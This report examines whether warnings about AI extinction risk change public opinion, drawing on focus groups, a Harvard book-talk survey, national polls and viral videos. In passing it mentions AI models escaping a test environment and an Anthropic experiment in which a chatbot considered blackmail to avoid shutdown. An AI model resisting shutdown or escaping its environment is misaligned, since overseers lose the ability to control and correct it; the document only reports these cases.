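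After hearing the second script, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which lorries and other machines come alive and kill people. Engagious thinks its own mention of Hollywood may have prompted them. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that such films make the danger seem unserious, but the participants who named them apparently took the danger more seriously than the first groups had. Still, a film about lorries coming alive does little to explain instrumental convergence. An account of the escape teaches people about motive only if it explains what the models were trying to achieve. Listeners who hear only "escaped", "hacked" and "deceived" will probably picture a prisoner or a crook.

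The groups in both rounds responded well to the policies, which included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the measures, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. The groups also heard an optimistic script about AI's benefits and found many of its claims about health, food and the economy hard to believe. Presenting both sides is a better test than presenting only one, although a real opponent might have written a stronger script.

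In the first round, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners who want only testing, reporting and a kill switch may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. Those who want a worldwide halt need a stronger reason, because they are asking for something far more drastic. A single escape is a weak reason, because someone who became worried when the models got out could reasonably stop worrying once OpenAI had repaired the test environment.

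## Live audiences and opinion polls

Participants in focus groups and online experiments are usually paid to listen to warnings about AI. In ordinary life, people decide whether to go to a talk, buy a book or finish a video. A survey at a Harvard lecture in March 2026 recorded the responses of an audience that had chosen to attend, while national polls also include people who would never have gone.

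### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that an AI trained on human writing might be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

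Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. They had to assume that nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain those companies. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

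These averages are rough because people chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would have moved up one range, which counted as a rise of 20 points.

The event had the most effect on people who knew the least about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
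|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups arrived with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to rise. Perhaps the others had already heard the arguments and made up their minds. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have underrated how much they knew beforehand. The experts also rated their own expertise, and there were only ten of them, so the 20% whose estimates fell were two people.

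Luck is unlikely to explain the overall rise. The chance of getting 29 or more heads in 35 tosses of a fair coin is about 1 in 17,000. Several other explanations remain possible.

The audience may have been unusually open to the argument. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%, though they weren't asked to assume that companies would be unrestrained. Another 40 people in the audience answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the 89 who remained would look easier to persuade than the whole audience was.

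The Harvard poll also had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have answered after an hour with a sceptic or on another subject. The audience may have guessed which answer Soares would like. In the AI Impacts survey, which used written arguments and a broader sample, 20% of people gave a higher answer afterwards and 15% gave a lower one, compared with 33% and 7% at Harvard.

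Soares gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the paper, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the issue. His involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, and he and Kestin list most of these limitations themselves. But they also ran the event and chose the questions, and they would have had less reason to publish if the audience's views hadn't changed.

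They also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. However, agreeing is easy because respondents don't have to say which other problem should get less attention.

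### Likely, but not a priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that did make people choose. The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which means that only about 2% did both:

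*27% − 25% = 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two*

*2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% of those who thought extinction likely*

*(6 − 2) ÷ 73 ≈ 5% of everyone else*

These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than anyone else to call it a top issue.

Voters who leave AI out of their top two issues may still care about the risk. They can name only two, and a sick parent or a rent increase may be more pressing. Some may expect extinction to be far off, as the students in Budapest did when they put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. Others may doubt that any politician could prevent it.

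Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that AI has affected most. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a leading issue only after a crisis. That would be a much bigger problem for people who warn of extinction than for people who warn of unemployment, since voters can still respond after losing their jobs.

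*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study that Clearer Thinking, whose podcast had interviewed Soares, ran in October 2025. In the study, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence ranked 13th, above only low-quality AI content, relationships with chatbots and the suffering of AI itself. But its average rating was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned", and many scores were too close for the exact order to mean much.

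The study also included a small experiment relevant to Bostrom's argument. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description. The description of superintelligence illustrates instrumental convergence with an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible.

Across all 16 topics, the longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that more detail doesn't make people much more worried. The explanation of superintelligence may have raised concern by more or less than that average. Some readers were probably skimming by the tenth description.

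Answers to the 16 questions were also correlated with each other, at 0.48 on average for any two. Someone who worried a lot about scams was likely to worry about superintelligence too. Answers to a poll about extinction may therefore reflect a good deal of general unease about AI.

### One question, repeated since 2023

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The most useful series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) asked again that November, MarketingProfs reports a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more.

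| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be sampling error. It happened while AI was improving quickly and campaigners were still warning about it. The April 2023 figure may have been unusually high, since the poll came days after a widely read open letter called for a six-month pause. The later rise is less certain, because the June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and two polls with that margin must differ by nearly 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

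In October 2025, Travis M. found no link between politics and overall concern about AI, and was glad the issue had not yet become partisan. More recent results differ sharply by politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%.

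The Pew Research Center has polled more regularly on a milder question. Every year since 2021 it has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026. Among adults under 30, though, it kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

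*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. By 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. One in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, so some of this alarm may come from imagining AI as human-like, which Yudkowsky and Soares tell audiences to avoid.

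### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults polled in September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 12 points higher than the figure for even the liberals in YouGov's latest results. YouGov asks whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race, and something could threaten human survival without ending it. Although the samples also differed, a headline writer could report either figure as the share of Americans who fear extinction.

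The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might say "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible, or "not very concerned" because it is so unlikely.

Asking about likelihood doesn't solve the problem. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is almost double the 27% in The Argument's poll eight months later. It's unlikely that half of these people changed their minds while warnings were multiplying. More probably, the wording, the answer options or the choice of registered voters explains the gap.

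In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 43% who were concerned in June 2025 that AI would. The first figure should be higher, because it should include everyone who fears AI as well as people who fear only nuclear weapons. Naming a specific technology may make extinction easier to imagine, much as mentioning an invasion of Poland made a break in US-Soviet relations easier to imagine for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

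### Polls after the September warnings

Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, pollsters were asking about extinction from AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, describes a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the trend stated in its title.

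One repeated poll question showed less sign of growing concern. Quinnipiac University's September poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. But people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

Not everyone who feared for human survival had a misaligned AI in mind, either. When Quinnipiac University asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a dictator or a terrorist, without accepting any of Bostrom's argument.

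Polls found broad support for government action on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations.

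Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who took part in the October poll, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But he said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

The November midterm elections were a good test of how important voters considered AI, and it did not come near the top. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In the Associated Press's election poll, covered in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

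The three outcomes don't seem to have moved together. By the autumn most Americans told pollsters that they saw a real risk from AI and were worried about it, but probably few voted mainly on the issue. It is harder to say how far each one moved, because nobody appears to have repeated The Argument's two questions after September. Hiscott and Hendrycks were right that attention to AI risk had surged that month, but two months later voters were still more concerned about the price of groceries.

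### Books, videos and documentaries

Campaigners can count their audience much more easily than they can measure its opinions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller, although bestseller lists don't give sales figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by the spring of 2026 the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube. An episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* sponsored by ControlAI had drawn 1.8 million views.

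The newspaper also gives an example that shows view counts don't measure how convincing a video is. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. By his account, he changed only the title, so the additional viewers clicked because of a word that suggests a human criminal.

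A video's view count can exceed the number of people who watched it, since one enthusiast can watch a trailer five times, and it can include people who gave up after half a minute. People who choose a video about AI killing everyone may also already be worried, like the audience at Harvard.

Suppose, generously, that Spartz's 10 million views came from 10 million different American adults and that the video persuaded one in ten of them. The country has roughly 270 million adults:

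*10 million × 0.1 = 1 million people persuaded*

*1 million ÷ 270 million ≈ 0.4% of adults*

A poll with a margin of error of 4 points could not detect a much smaller change in opinion, so neither a flat poll nor a rising one shows whether a video worked. Only an experiment that randomly chose who saw the video could show that.

### What else could have raised concern

Most polls offer only timing as evidence about causes, and the timing doesn't suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares's book raised concern. YouGov recorded the rise from 37% to 43% by June 2025, and the book came out in September. Pew's jump came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, the open letter circulated and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. A yearly poll can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the warnings.

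The same difficulty affects the autumn of 2026. Coxon's post came less than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and news coverage of one often mentioned the other. The break-in alone probably hadn't changed opinion nationwide, since most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of it. Many people may have first learned of it through Coxon's warning.

Fear for jobs is a stronger explanation than it may seem, because it grew well before September. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers who feared technology would make their own job obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27%. People who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about others, so someone who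 has become angry about layoffs may also give a gloomier answer about extinction.

The earlier figures count against this explanation. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of American workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, and the share worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35%. Concern about extinction still rose during the spring of 2025.

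Opposition to data centres may also affect opinion on other questions about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. This was the AI issue that clearly reached voters, and it is unrelated to what a superintelligence would want.

Using AI regularly might reassure people or frighten them. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26% of all Americans. But people who like AI will use it more, so this doesn't show that using it made them hopeful. Young adults, though, have become more negative about AI even as they have adopted it, according to Gallup (2026). And in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of the public as a whole.

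None of these causes easily explains why liberals became much more worried and conservatives did not. Both groups use the same chatbots, and a conservative truck driver has as much to fear from self-driving trucks as a liberal one. Donald Trump opposed slowing AI down, and people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. If they did so here, some of the rise in concern since 2023 reflects what Americans think of Trump, and a clearer explanation of the paperclip maximizer would have had little effect on that part of the rise.
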